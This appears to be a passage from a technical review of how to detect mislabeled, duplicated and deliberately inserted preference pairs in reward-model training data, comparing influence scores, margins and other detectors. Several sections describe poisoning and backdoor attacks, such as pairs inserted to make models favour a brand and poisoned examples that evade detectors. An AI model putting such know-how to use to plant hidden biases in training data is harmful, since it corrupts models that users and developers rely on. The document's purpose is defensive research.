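| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 | 12 | 21 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.582 | 0.533 | 12 | 22 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 | 13 | 22 |
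| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 | 23 |

These ratios overstate the wasted effort, because HH already contained wrong labels before any were flipped. To find some of them, Min and colleagues repeated the procedure on the original labels. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, then judged the 100 most harmful pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the labels.

| Pairs judged | Mislabeled | Correct | Tie |
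|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful, length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random, length | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most harmful, sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random, sycophancy | 33 | 59 | 8 |

About half of the pairs at the top of the list are mislabeled, and the rest are correct or tied. Among randomly chosen pairs, about one in eight is mislabeled in the length experiment and a third are in the sycophancy experiment. Both differences are too large to be chance, although the higher random rate makes the sycophancy result less impressive. The two experiments drew on different parts of HH, so the rate of wrong labels can vary a lot within one dataset.

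Even among the 100 pairs with the worst scores in the survey, more than a third had the right label, so flagged pairs should not be corrected automatically.

### Choosing the validation set

A poor choice of validation set can reverse the ranking. When Min and colleagues replaced their validation set of short preferred responses with one of long preferred responses, keeping the reward model and the flipped pairs the same, the AUC for length fell from 0.800 to 0.202. Reversing the second ranking would give an AUC of 0.798, almost the same as the original. A mixed set of long and short preferred responses did worse than the short set but still found flipped pairs.

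A developer has to suspect a particular bias before building the best set of examples to detect it. A set chosen to expose a bias toward long answers will also mark as harmful some pairs in which the longer answer is better.

The set of trusted comparisons can be small. Accuracy stopped improving once random subsets of it reached about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy, few enough for an expert to label in a day or two.

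It matters more that the validation pairs resemble the training data. Min and colleagues tried 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, with messier prompts from real users and responses from a newer language model. They again chose pairs with a shorter preferred response. The AUC for length dropped to 0.620, no better in practice than the 0.616 from the model's own confidence, which needs no validation set. A developer who has a trusted public benchmark but no trusted labels for their own data should expect the same difficulty.

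### Correcting labels and labelers

Min and colleagues next flipped the labels of the pairs with the most harmful scores and retrained the reward model. The table shows its accuracy on four validation sets, each named for the kind of response preferred in it. The table gives the number of flips relative to the number of errors the researchers had introduced.

| Training labels | Short | Long | Less sycophantic | More sycophantic |
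|---|---|---|---|---|
| With introduced errors | 49.9% | 44.9% | 55.6% | 74.0% |
| Half as many flips | 54.5% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| As many flips | 59.4% | 40.8% | 62.0% | 69.3% |
| 1.5 times as many flips | 64.1% | 38.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| Original HH labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 62.6% | 74.0% |

With the most flips, the reward model did better on the targeted sets than one trained on the original labels. Min and colleagues suggest that the flips also corrected errors already in HH. But accuracy fell on the opposite sets, and how much that matters depends on the size of each set. On the short and long sets combined, accuracy rose only from 47 to 49 percent, which is no better than chance and matches the model trained on the original labels. The length experiment shows that relabeling changed how the model scores length, but gives little evidence that it made the model more accurate overall.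 The sycophancy result is more encouraging, since correct answers on the two sets combined rose from 206 to 225 out of 321.

Influence scores might also help labelers correct themselves. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, and different versions of a non-expert, Bob. Alice and Bob choose the better response using the same scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but they weight the scores differently. Alice counts verbosity slightly against a response, while every version of Bob counts it in favor. Bob labels 8,218 training pairs, Alice labels 432 validation pairs, and at first they agree about 73 percent of the time.

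The procedure for adjusting Bob's weights has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. Calculate the influence of each of his pairs on the loss over Alice's labels.
3. Split his pairs at the median into a more harmful half and a more helpful half.
4. Fit a linear classifier that separates the halves using the four scores, and give Bob its weights.

Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 points, and the accuracy of a reward model trained on his labels rose by 2.2 points. Using Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbors to split the pairs made both worse. About 50 of Alice's labels were enough. Min and colleagues acknowledge that real labelers are harder to correct, because two people may disagree about how correct a response is, and nobody can adopt a new set of weights exactly.

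### Pruning a small dataset

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested a more ordinary use, pruning pairs from a dataset with whatever errors it already had. They trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on roughly 8,500 pairs of summaries from TL;DR. To save computation, they kept only pairs with a short summary and left out the original posts, so the model had to choose the better summary without seeing the text it summarized.

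Removing the most harmful 10 percent of pairs raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. The test set had 1,000 pairs, so each accuracy figure had a standard error of about 1.5 points. Removing 15 percent left accuracy about the same as with the full dataset.

Influence functions and gradient similarity largely agreed on the worst pairs, but their agreement on the best pairs was close to chance. Pruning by influence helped slightly, while pruning by gradient similarity did not. This is puzzling, because if both methods remove mostly the same pairs, the effects should be similar. At least part of the difference is probably noise.

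Removing the pairs ranked as most helpful had a much larger effect. The reward model did no better than chance without the top 30 percent by gradient similarity, and was about 56 percent accurate without the top 30 percent by influence. The rankings clearly contain information, but helpful pairs may be easier to find than harmful ones.

### Why the highest scores may not mark the best pairs

In their study of DPO, Zhang and colleagues found that pairs of medium influence were the most useful. They scored the training pairs by gradient similarity, with a high score meaning a helpful pair, then divided the pairs into thirds and continued training on each third separately.

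Training on the lowest third made the model worse on 300 test pairs, as expected of mislabeled or ambiguous data. With the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, even though the average margin kept growing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which the model becomes extremely confident about some pairs and gets worse on many others. Only the middle third steadily improved both the test loss and the average margin.

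They therefore proposed a truncated influence function, which keeps a pair only if

δ_small < I(z) < δ_large,

where I(z) is the pair's score and the two thresholds are percentiles chosen by the developer. The lower threshold removes pairs that seem harmful. The upper one removes pairs that match the validation set suspiciously well, since the validation labels are also imperfect.

The finding may not apply to influence functions that include curvature. Training only on pairs whose gradients point in a widely shared direction could easily cause overfitting, and correcting for curvature already lowers the scores of such pairs. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with that correction, or on a reward model.

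Scoring by gradients is slow, so Zhang and colleagues use the two cheap substitutes described earlier, loss difference and implicit reward margin. The loss difference works because of a first-order approximation. If the auxiliary model takes one step of size η down the gradient of the validation loss V, the loss on pair z changes by

ℓ(z, θ) − ℓ(z, θ_val) ≈ η ∇ℓ(z, θ)·∇V(θ),

which is η times the gradient similarity. In practice the auxiliary model takes many steps, so the match is only approximate.

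The reward margin has no such derivation, and it stops working as training continues. On one model, its correlation with gradient similarity fell from 0.67 early in training to 0.06 after five passes through the data, probably because the model had by then fitted its training labels, including the incorrect ones. The margin is therefore best calculated early in training.

The final method trains for one pass, keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both substitutes, and retrains on those. With Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 64 percent of about 49,000 pairs. On AlpacaEval, a set of test prompts, the retrained model's responses beat those of the model before DPO 87 percent of the time. The win rate was 78 percent with all the data, 81 percent with pairs selected using GPT-4's ratings, and 84 percent with pairs selected using a separate reward model. Training on the discarded pairs gave 61 percent.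 Flipping 10 to 40 percent of the validation labels reduced the benefit, but in many cases the selected data still did better than the full dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a pair that helps one model can harm another. Their method selected partly different pairs for each of five models, with more overlap between models from the same family. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's ratings, which are the same for every model, helped most models but lowered one result for Qwen3-8B from 62 to 52 percent. That result comes from only 80 prompts, and noise in the scores would also produce different selections. The conclusion is plausible because a model gains little from a pair if it has already learned what the pair shows, but whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on the model. Reusing a list from another model is therefore safer for finding labeling errors than for choosing the most useful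 training data.

### Simpler detectors

Reward margins work much better on pairs that the reward model has not trained on. Wang and colleagues used their ten reward models to rank held-out HH pairs by average margin, then asked GPT-4 to label them. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4 percent of the original labels for the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54.4 percent for pairs with margins near zero, and 95.6 percent for the 500 pairs with the highest margins. GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases, so GPT-4's disagreement rates aren't true error rates. A developer could get held-out margins for a whole dataset by splitting it into five parts and scoring each part with a reward model trained on the other four.

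Wang and colleagues also divided the training data into ten groups by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest-margin groups did worse than chance on the validation set, so many of the labels in those groups were probably wrong. Models trained on the next two groups performed close to chance.

Disagreement among the ten models was a poorer guide to errors. The models disagreed most about the size of the margin at both ends of the ranking, so a pair with high disagreement could be either badly mislabeled or obviously correct, whereas the average margin separates these two cases.

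A reward model can also check a pair by its self-influence, the effect that the pair has on its own loss. In the notation used earlier, its size is

(1 − σ(m))² gᵀ H⁻¹ g,

which is large when the model fits the pair badly and few other pairs constrain the same direction. It needs no validation set. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) found it useful for detecting mistakes in ordinary classification data after researchers changed 10 percent of the labels at random. Systematic errors should be harder to detect this way, because pairs with the same error support one another. A correct pair on a rare subject can also have high self-influence.

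*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates label errors from even simpler features, such as response lengths and the implicit reward margin. During DPO, it fits a logistic regression on these features to predict the probability that each label is wrong. It then uses that probability in training, so the developer doesn't have to decide which pairs are mislabeled.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways to clean preference data but did not include influence functions. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored the resulting model's responses with a separate reward model. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods after removing the pairs each one flagged.

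| Pairs removed | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagreed with the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Lowest margins under eight reward models trained on the same data | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Most of six public reward models disagreed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| All six disagreed | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

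A majority vote of public reward models did best on all four datasets. Part of its advantage may come from the scoring, since the reward model that graded the responses could favor the same kinds of responses as the voting models. The last row is hard to explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models rejected halved the score, but removing all the pairs that most of them rejected, a larger set that includes the first, raised it by a third. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of this.

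The comparison measures the trained policy, not the detectors. Yeh and Li point out that they could not calculate how many errors each method found or how many correct pairs it flagged, because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong. They read 50 of the pairs that the majority vote rejected in HelpSteer2 and found that many had vague or empty prompts. Removing such pairs may improve the data even if none of them were mislabeled.

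SAFER, the method Shi and colleagues used to choose labels to flip in their poisoning experiments, can also find pairs to remove. A sparse autoencoder found features in the reward model's activations, and GPT-4o helped pick out 32 related to safety. A pair scores high if its preferred response activates the safe features more, and the unsafe ones less, than its rejected response does. The lowest-scoring pairs seem to reward unsafe behavior. The table shows RewardBench safety scores after removing 4 percent of about 102,000 pairs.

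| Pairs removed | 1B reward model | 3B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| Random | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Chosen by reward margin | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Chosen by SAFER | 94.2 | 96.5 |

SAFER did better than both alternatives at every level of removal from 2 to 10 percent, although some of the differences were tiny. Results were best at 4 percent, and Shi and colleagues suggest that removing more also discarded rare but useful pairs. The developer chooses a concept instead of supplying a validation set, so the method suits someone who can name the problem but has no trusted comparisons. It would miss a factual error unrelated to safety.

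### When influence is worth its cost

Influence is most useful when labelers have made the same mistake many times. The reward model's losses and margins then no longer reveal the mistake, but influence computed on 50 to 100 trusted comparisons from the same source still can. For isolated mistakes, held-out margins or a current AI judge are a sensible first choice, since neither needs gradients or a validation set that targets a particular bias.

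Reviewing pairs by hand takes far longer than computing their influence. In Min and colleagues' length experiment, a reviewer would need to read about 5,500 pairs in order of influence, or 9,700 in order of confidence, to find 80 percent of the flipped labels. At one minute per pair, ranking by influence saves about 70 hours. Scoring 15,000 pairs with compressed gradients should take less than two hours, based on the 11 hours it took to score 100,000. An AI judge changes this calculation because it can read every pair. In Goodfire's DPO work, a judge cost only about 50 percent more than the gradient method LESS.

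There is little evidence of how well the methods find wrong labels in larger datasets. Min and colleagues timed the calculation on 100,000 pairs but used only 15,000 to test whether it finds wrong labels. Driss and colleagues (about 155,000 comparisons) and Goodfire's researchers (378,000) improved their models by removing flagged pairs, but neither group measured how many of those pairs were mislabeled. At the error rate and accuracy of the length experiment, a developer with a million pairs would have to read about 370,000 of them to find 80 percent of the wrong labels, so they could check only the top of the list by hand.

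## How well do the methods find duplicated and deliberately inserted pairs?

No published work seems to test whether attribution methods find duplicated or deliberately inserted preference pairs. For exact copies, comparing the text takes less compute and is more reliable. For inserted pairs, the most encouraging results come from image, speech and text classifiers, and the methods with the best results start from an example of what the attack changed. Both kinds of pair are hard to find with influence scores because they usually come in groups, while each score measures the effect of a single pair.

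### How similar pairs mask one another

Suppose labelers have compared responses A and B 20 times and each has won 10 times, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores. Adding six false copies of a win for A gives A 16 wins and 10 losses, which raises its score to ln(16/10) = 0.470 above B's.

The influence estimate for removing one copy is its push, 10/26, divided by the total curvature, 26 × (16/26) × (10/26). This comes to 1/16, or 0.0625. The estimates for all six copies sum to 0.375, a fifth less than their true joint effect of 0.470. The shortfall grows with the number of copies.

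| False copies of a win | Estimate for one copy | Sum of the estimates | True joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.063 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.033 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 90 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 2.30 |

With k copies of a pair, each copy has an estimated influence of 1/(10 + k). The sum of these estimates never reaches 1, while the true combined effect keeps growing as copies are added. An attacker can therefore make each inserted pair look less important by inserting more copies.

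The false copies also cannot be distinguished from the ten genuine wins by influence alone. All 16 comparisons have exactly the same score because they enter the training loss in the same way. Each of the ten losses has an estimated influence of 0.1 in the opposite direction. Someone who sorted the 26 comparisons by size of influence would inspect all ten honest losses before reaching a false copy.

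The estimate improves if the copies count as one group. For k identical pairs, each with leverage h, the joint effect is approximately

k × (ordinary estimate for one pair) / (1 − kh).

Here h is 1/26, so the formula gives 0.488 for the six copies, much closer to 0.470. The correction can be large even when no single pair looks unusual. For example, if twenty identical pairs each have a leverage of 0.045, close to the average in the earlier example of a linear head with 100,000 pairs, their combined leverage is 0.9. The formula then puts their joint effect at ten times the sum of the separate estimates. Applying the correction requires knowing which pairs belong together.

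*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) examines larger groups of similar examples in ordinary classifiers. Adding up the influence scores usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, but the estimates consistently tracked the actual effects. Summed scores may therefore help a developer decide which of several groups has the largest effect, even if they get its size wrong.

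### Duplicates and overlap in public datasets

Published figures for exact duplicates in preference datasets are hard to find, but merged collections clearly contain copies. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) combined five public DPO datasets and found that one of them, TuluDPO, overlaps substantially with another, UltraFeedback. They removed the duplicates and filtered the rest for quality. The resulting dataset was 30 percent smaller than TuluDPO and produced better models, but they didn't test the two steps separately, so the experiment does not show how much removing the copies helped.

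Near copies may be much more common than exact ones. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 13,197 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, exact matching flagged 5.8 percent as duplicates and approximate matching flagged 31.3 percent. These figures do not measure the share of duplicated preference pairs, because two pairs can share a prompt but compare different responses.

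There is more evidence on overlap between datasets and the tests that developers use to evaluate models:

- *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) pools 148,211 pairs from six sources, including two versions of UltraFeedback. Of the 24,806 pairs set aside for a final test, 2,245 (9 percent) had a prompt that also appeared elsewhere in the pool. Only 121 shared a prompt with the training set.
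- *Skywork-Reward* (2024) warns that about 5,000 prompts in its dataset of 80,000 pairs may overlap with RewardBench.
- The creators of *UltraFeedback* (2023) searched for shared sequences of 13 words and removed 48 matches with three test sets. A later search for sequences of eight words, which Lambert describes, found that the dataset also overlapped with TruthfulQA, a test outside the original search.

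Overlap between the training and validation data distorts influence scores as well as accuracy. If a validation pair has a copy in the training data, the two gradients are identical, so the copy always counts as helpful for that validation pair. In a validation set of 50 pairs, one exact copy adds 0.02 to a training pair's average cosine similarity. If both copies have the same wrong label, the method rates the mislabeled training pair as helpful. Developers should therefore remove overlap before computing influence.

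*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a thorough version of this cleaning. The researchers removed duplicates across all their sources, along with any pair that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark prompt. They then searched both prompts and responses for shared sequences as short as five words and had a language model review the matches. The review found no further real overlap.

### Comparing text or comparing gradients

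The simplest way to find copies is hashing, which turns each text into a short code so that identical texts get identical codes. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing training data, hashes the prompt together with the preferred and rejected responses. If the order of the responses affects the code, hashing misses copies with flipped labels. Sorting the two responses alphabetically before hashing gives these copies the same code as the original.

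Hashing cannot distinguish a copied judgment from an independent one. In the example above, the ten genuine wins have the same text as the six false copies, so deleting all but one of the 16 would discard nine genuine wins. Separating them requires other information, such as who labeled each pair and when.

Approximate matching, usually with a method called MinHash, compares short sequences of characters or words, so it catches light edits. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which concerns prompts for image generators, notes that it can also remove prompts that share a template but differ in meaning. The paper instead compares embeddings, which represent meaning as a list of numbers, and treats two prompts as duplicates when their cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. *RouteLLM* (2024) uses a stricter threshold of 0.95 to find overlap between preference data and test questions. Embeddings catch paraphrases, but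 they could also match two questions about different doses of the same drug, which need different answers.

Comparing gradients could in principle find pairs that text comparison misses because they are worded differently, even though they push the reward model in the same direction. The gradients of two exact copies have a cosine similarity of 1, or −1 if one copy's label is flipped. Anyone who has already stored compressed gradients for influence scores could search them for close neighbors with little extra computation. This has no advantage over hashing for exact copies, and whether it finds paraphrased duplicates more reliably than embeddings is an open question.

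### How Shapley values divide credit among copies

Adding up leave-one-out effects loses part of a group's joint effect, but Data Shapley, which averages a pair's effect over many subsets of the data, does not. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) lists two properties that explain why: equivalent examples get equal values, and the values of all examples add up to the value of the whole dataset.

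But copying still changes who gets the credit. Suppose a single judgment is worth 1 and further copies add nothing. If an honest contributor and a copier each supply it once, each gets 1/2. If the copier adds five more copies, each of the seven copies gets 1/7, so the copier's total rises to 6/7 and the honest contributor's falls to 1/7. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that a contributor never loses by duplicating data, as long as each example adds less value the more data there already is. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proposes a version that keeps the original value with the original contributors, however many copies someone else makes, but it requires knowing who contributed the data first.

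Neither version of Data Shapley solves the detection problem. Ordinary Data Shapley gives a false copy the same value as a genuine judgment with the same content, and that value shrinks as the number of copies grows.

### Why inserted pairs are harder to find than random errors

A random labeling error usually contradicts similar pairs, so a reward model that has learned from the rest of the data tends to disagree with the wrong label. Deliberately inserted pairs, however, can support one another and may contain nothing false.

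Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, had a language model write responses that resembled the preferred ones but mentioned a target, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, positively or negatively. They added 2,000 pairs to a dataset of 44,000 and 3,500 pairs to another of 349,000. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed at 71.8 percent on the smaller dataset and went from 72.6 to 72.7 percent on the larger. But they scored the inserted kind of response above the original preferred response more often, with the share of comparisons rising from 22 to 88 percent on the smaller dataset and from 65 to 90 percent on the larger. The researchers conclude that detection is ineffective against this attack, but they argue this mainly from how closely the inserted responses resemble real ones, which is weaker evidence than a test of actual detectors would be.

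A model can also fit inserted examples unusually well, as probably happened with the flipped pairs of Wu and colleagues. In the supervised fine-tuning experiments in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned examples had lower loss than clean ones after two passes through the data. A filter that flagged high loss had an AUC of 0.03 or less on all three tasks, far worse than guessing. Flagging low loss would have separated the two groups almost perfectly here, but a defender would have to know in advance that poisoned examples had the lower loss, and a large dataset contains many clean examples that the model has learned just as well.

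The most informative detection figures for inserted preference pairs come from reward models for images. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack that slightly alters an ordinary image so that the reward model's internal features match those of a different concept, such as blood. The altered image looks normal and fits its prompt, so honest labelers choose it over a worse image. In a small test of 120 pairs, people preferred the altered image 92 percent of the time and marked fewer than 1 percent of the pairs as suspicious.

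The researchers tried six statistical detectors. The table shows the share of inserted pairs each one caught while wrongly flagging 1 or 5 percent of clean pairs.

| Detector | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, preferred image | 0.81 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, difference between images | 0.53 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation forest, preferred image | 0.42 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
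| Isolation forest, difference between images | 0.39 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Low score for the preferred image | 0.66 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Low reward margin | 0.67 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The first four detectors look for unusual features, and the last two use a reward model trained on clean data. Even the best result would be of little practical use. If 200 of 10,000 pairs were inserted, the first detector would catch about 48 of them and wrongly flag 490 clean pairs. Its AUC may also overstate how well it detects insertion, because most of the clean images came from different image generators than the inserted ones, and the detector could be responding to that difference.

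None of the six is an attribution method. An influence score aimed at the right concept might do better, because the altered image resembles that concept in the features the reward model uses. The researchers did not try this. Text also has no exact equivalent of an image change too small to see.

### Starting from a suspicious output

Attribution is most likely to find inserted pairs when someone has already noticed a suspicious output. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) argues that, in language models, unsafe training data probably has an unusually large influence on unsafe outputs, which distinguishes it from other data. Suppose an assistant keeps recommending one brand of painkiller because someone inserted twenty pairs that favor it. The developer can measure each training pair's influence on the score of a response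 that names the brand minus the score of an ordinary response. The inserted pairs would all raise this difference, while most other pairs would barely affect it.

Ordinary influence scores can miss a group of inserted examples even when the group is clearly responsible for a model's predictions. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) created a deliberately easy test by adding 150 handwritten zeros, all labeled "airplane", to 10,000 pictures of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained on the combined data classified every new zero as an airplane, while networks trained without the zeros did little better than chance. None of four standard methods, including influence functions and TracIn, consistently ranked the added zeros among the five most influential examples. Influence functions ranked pictures of frogs highest.

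The zeros had tiny gradients and influence scores because their loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the other pictures. Their loss was so low because the zeros reinforced one another, which helped the networks learn them quickly.

Renormalized influence corrects for this by dividing each gradient by its length. For a preference pair, this removes the factor 1 − σ(m) and leaves only the direction of the margin's gradient. Without renormalization, a pair that the model gets wrong by a margin of 2 has 49 times the weight of an inserted pair that the model ranks as labeled by a margin of 4. With it, the two count equally. The most successful version, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), adds up cosine similarities over saved checkpoints:

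Σₜ ηₜ cos(∇ℓ(z, θₜ), ∇ℓ(v, θₜ)),

where z is the training example and v is the suspicious case, labeled with the model's own verdict. GAS scores every training example at every checkpoint, so identical copies get identical scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that a variant of TracIn, which counts only the training steps that used an example, can give two copies very different scores because they entered training at different times.

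GAS was tested on four published attacks. Each test started from an example that the attack had affected, then repeatedly removed the training examples with unusually high scores and retrained the model until it no longer misclassified that example.

| Attack | Inserted examples removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in image classification | 87.6% | 0.50% |
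| Poisoned text in sentiment classification | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Poisoned images aimed at one picture | 65.1% | 0.02% |

In the sentiment task, the method removed nearly all of the 50 inserted texts, along with about 13 of the 67,349 clean ones. Accuracy on ordinary test data changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The attack always failed on the starting example because the removals continued until it did. The last row shows that many inserted examples can remain in the data after the attack stops working on that example.

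These detection rates are much better than those in the image reward model study, but the comparison is unfair because GAS had an affected example to start from. The results also come from classifiers with fixed categories, and the largest classifier had only 125 million parameters. In a more recent test, Nautiyal applied several attribution methods to reinforcement learning, including one that was essentially GAS. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone worked about as well as that method, which is a reason for caution about GAS.

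When a suspicious output contains a distinctive keyword, a text search can sometimes replace attribution. Every pair that Baumgärtner and colleagues inserted mentions the target brand in at least one response, so searching the dataset for its name would find them all, along with any other pairs that mention it. Attribution is more useful when the suspicious behavior has no keyword, as with flattery or a tendency to dismiss safety warnings.

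Any group found this way still needs to be checked by removing it and refitting the model, which is quick for a linear head. For a chatbot ranking based on about 50,000 votes, Huang and colleagues' entire procedure, including the search for influential votes, took under three minutes on a laptop.

### Searching without a suspicious output

A blind search is much harder because the developer does not know which of the reward model's judgments the attacker wanted to change. Hammoudeh and Lowd tried to find the target as well as the inserted examples. Their method computes the influence of every training example on each of many test cases. An attack should show up as a test case with an unusual number of very influential training examples. To measure this, they convert each influence score v into

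(v − median) / Q,

where Q measures the spread of the scores and outliers barely affect it. They then rank the test cases by their κ-th largest value, so that one or two extreme scores are not enough to raise an alarm.

The method identified the affected cases almost perfectly for both backdoors and the poisoned text. For the attack aimed at one picture, the true target had an average rank of about 1.25 or better. When the researchers redesigned that attack to evade GAS, the average rank worsened only from 1.16 to 1.28. They expect the method to work poorly if there are fewer inserted examples than κ, if inserted examples make up a large share of the data (such as 10 percent), or if they look no more influential than clean examples.

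All of this depends on testing the affected case. A set of test prompts with no questions about pain relief would not reveal the painkiller attack, and a backdoor stays hidden unless a prompt happens to contain its trigger. The main obstacle is that nobody can list every comparison an attacker might care about. Computing power is less of an obstacle, because a developer can reuse stored, compressed gradients for each new test case.

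Ranking pairs by their effect on a general validation set is unlikely to help find inserted pairs. The inserted pairs in *Best-of-Venom* left average accuracy unchanged, so their average influence on ordinary comparisons may be close to zero. Even with a validation set built for the right bias, a developer would have to read many ordinary pairs. In the length experiment by Min and colleagues, catching 80 percent of the flipped pairs meant wrongly flagging about a third of the others. At that rate, a developer looking for 20 inserted pairs among 100,000 would read more than 33,000 ordinary pairs to find 16. This search is much harder than the one in Rosser and Lee's control, where half of the examples were bad.

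### Grouping pairs by labeler or source

Averaging influence scores by labeler can reveal patterns that single pairs don't show. Suppose the scores of honest pairs average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and those of dishonest pairs average 0.5. A single dishonest pair would be hard to tell from an honest one. But if a labeler contributed 400 pairs and all were dishonest, their average would be ten standard errors from zero. If only 20 of the 400 were dishonest, the average would be 0.025, or half a standard error, which is indistinguishable from chance. An attacker can also spread the pairs over many accounts, so an attack is possible even if no labeler's average looks unusual.

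Grouping also helps with masking, because the developer can retrain without all the data from one labeler or source and measure the joint effect. Goodfire's researchers did this with source models. The groups have to reflect where the data originally came from. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* treats the two versions of UltraFeedback as one family in some of its analyses, since they share an origin. If a developer counted them as separate sources, removing one could leave copies of the same judgments in the other.

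Labeler identities and original sources are easy to lose when datasets are merged and republished. A developer who collects new comparisons can record the labeler's identity, the source, and the time of labeling for every pair with almost no extra work.

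## What should be done with a flagged pair?

A developer can remove a flagged pair, reverse its label, rewrite one of its responses, or keep it and limit its weight in training. Removal is the safer default when nobody has read the pair, because wrongly removing a pair loses one comparison, while wrongly reversing its label adds an error to the data. Rewriting can have much larger effects, but the main evidence for this comes from supervised fine-tuning.

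### What each response assumes

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a business plan. The preferred response corrects an arithmetic error but opens with a paragraph of flattery, and the rejected response has no flattery but misses the error. A validation set that penalizes flattery could mark this pair as harmful.

Removing the pair makes sense only if it contains nothing worth keeping, and here it would discard a good lesson about accuracy. Reversing the label makes sense only if the rejected response is better, and here it would teach the reward model to favor the answer that misses the error. Rewriting the pair requires someone who can find the fault and fix it, in this case by cutting the flattery. Keeping the pair at a lower weight makes sense even when the flag is uncertain, but it weakens the lesson about accuracy along with the one about flattery.

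A flagged pair can also reflect a minority view. If 90 labelers prefer a detailed answer and ten prefer a short one, removing or reversing the ten dissenting votes makes the dataset unanimous. The reward model then learns to predict with near certainty that people prefer the detailed answer, even though one in ten disagrees.

Mistaken flags are common enough that reversing every flagged pair is risky. Reversing the 100 pairs that Min and colleagues scored as most harmful for length would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 correct labels wrong.

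Yeh and Li compared removing flagged pairs with reversing their labels, using DPO and five ways of flagging pairs on four datasets. Removal gave the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The largest gap came from PKU-SafeRLHF pairs whose labels most of six public reward models contradicted. Removing these pairs raised the average reward by a third, while reversing them halved it. Yeh and Li point out that reversal cannot repair a vague prompt or a pair of harmful responses, and that some of the flagged labels were correct.

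Reversing the labels of flagged pairs can work when most of those labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues reversed the labels on the 20% of their pairs with the lowest average margins, and reward models then learned more from those pairs. Models trained on those pairs with the original labels had done worse than chance, so reversal was likely to help. This result does not show that reversing the labels was better than removing the pairs.

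### Rewriting compared with reweighting

In supervised fine-tuning, changing what influential examples teach had much larger effects than deleting them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, trained four language models with one to seven billion parameters on 64,000 examples. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. The experiment had four steps:

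1. Use EK-FAC to score each example's influence on the probability of abstaining on 300 held-out questions.
2. Select the 1,600 most helpful and the 1,600 most harmful examples, each 2.5 percent of the data.
3. Delete each set, double its weight, or replace its responses with stock sentences that either decline to answer or agree to comply.
4. Retrain from the same starting model with the data in the same order, and repeat the changes on random examples for comparison.

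Deleting or doubling flagged examples had small, inconsistent effects. Neither reliably worked better than making the same change to random examples, and some changes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Rewriting responses clearly moved abstention in both directions. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions when the new responses declined to answer.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Most helpful rewritten | Most harmful rewritten |
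|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The models also declined more questions that have answers. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77 percent to 71 percent with the helpful set and 68 percent with the harmful set. Rewriting more examples, up to 3,200, generally strengthened the effect, but deleting or upweighting more did not.

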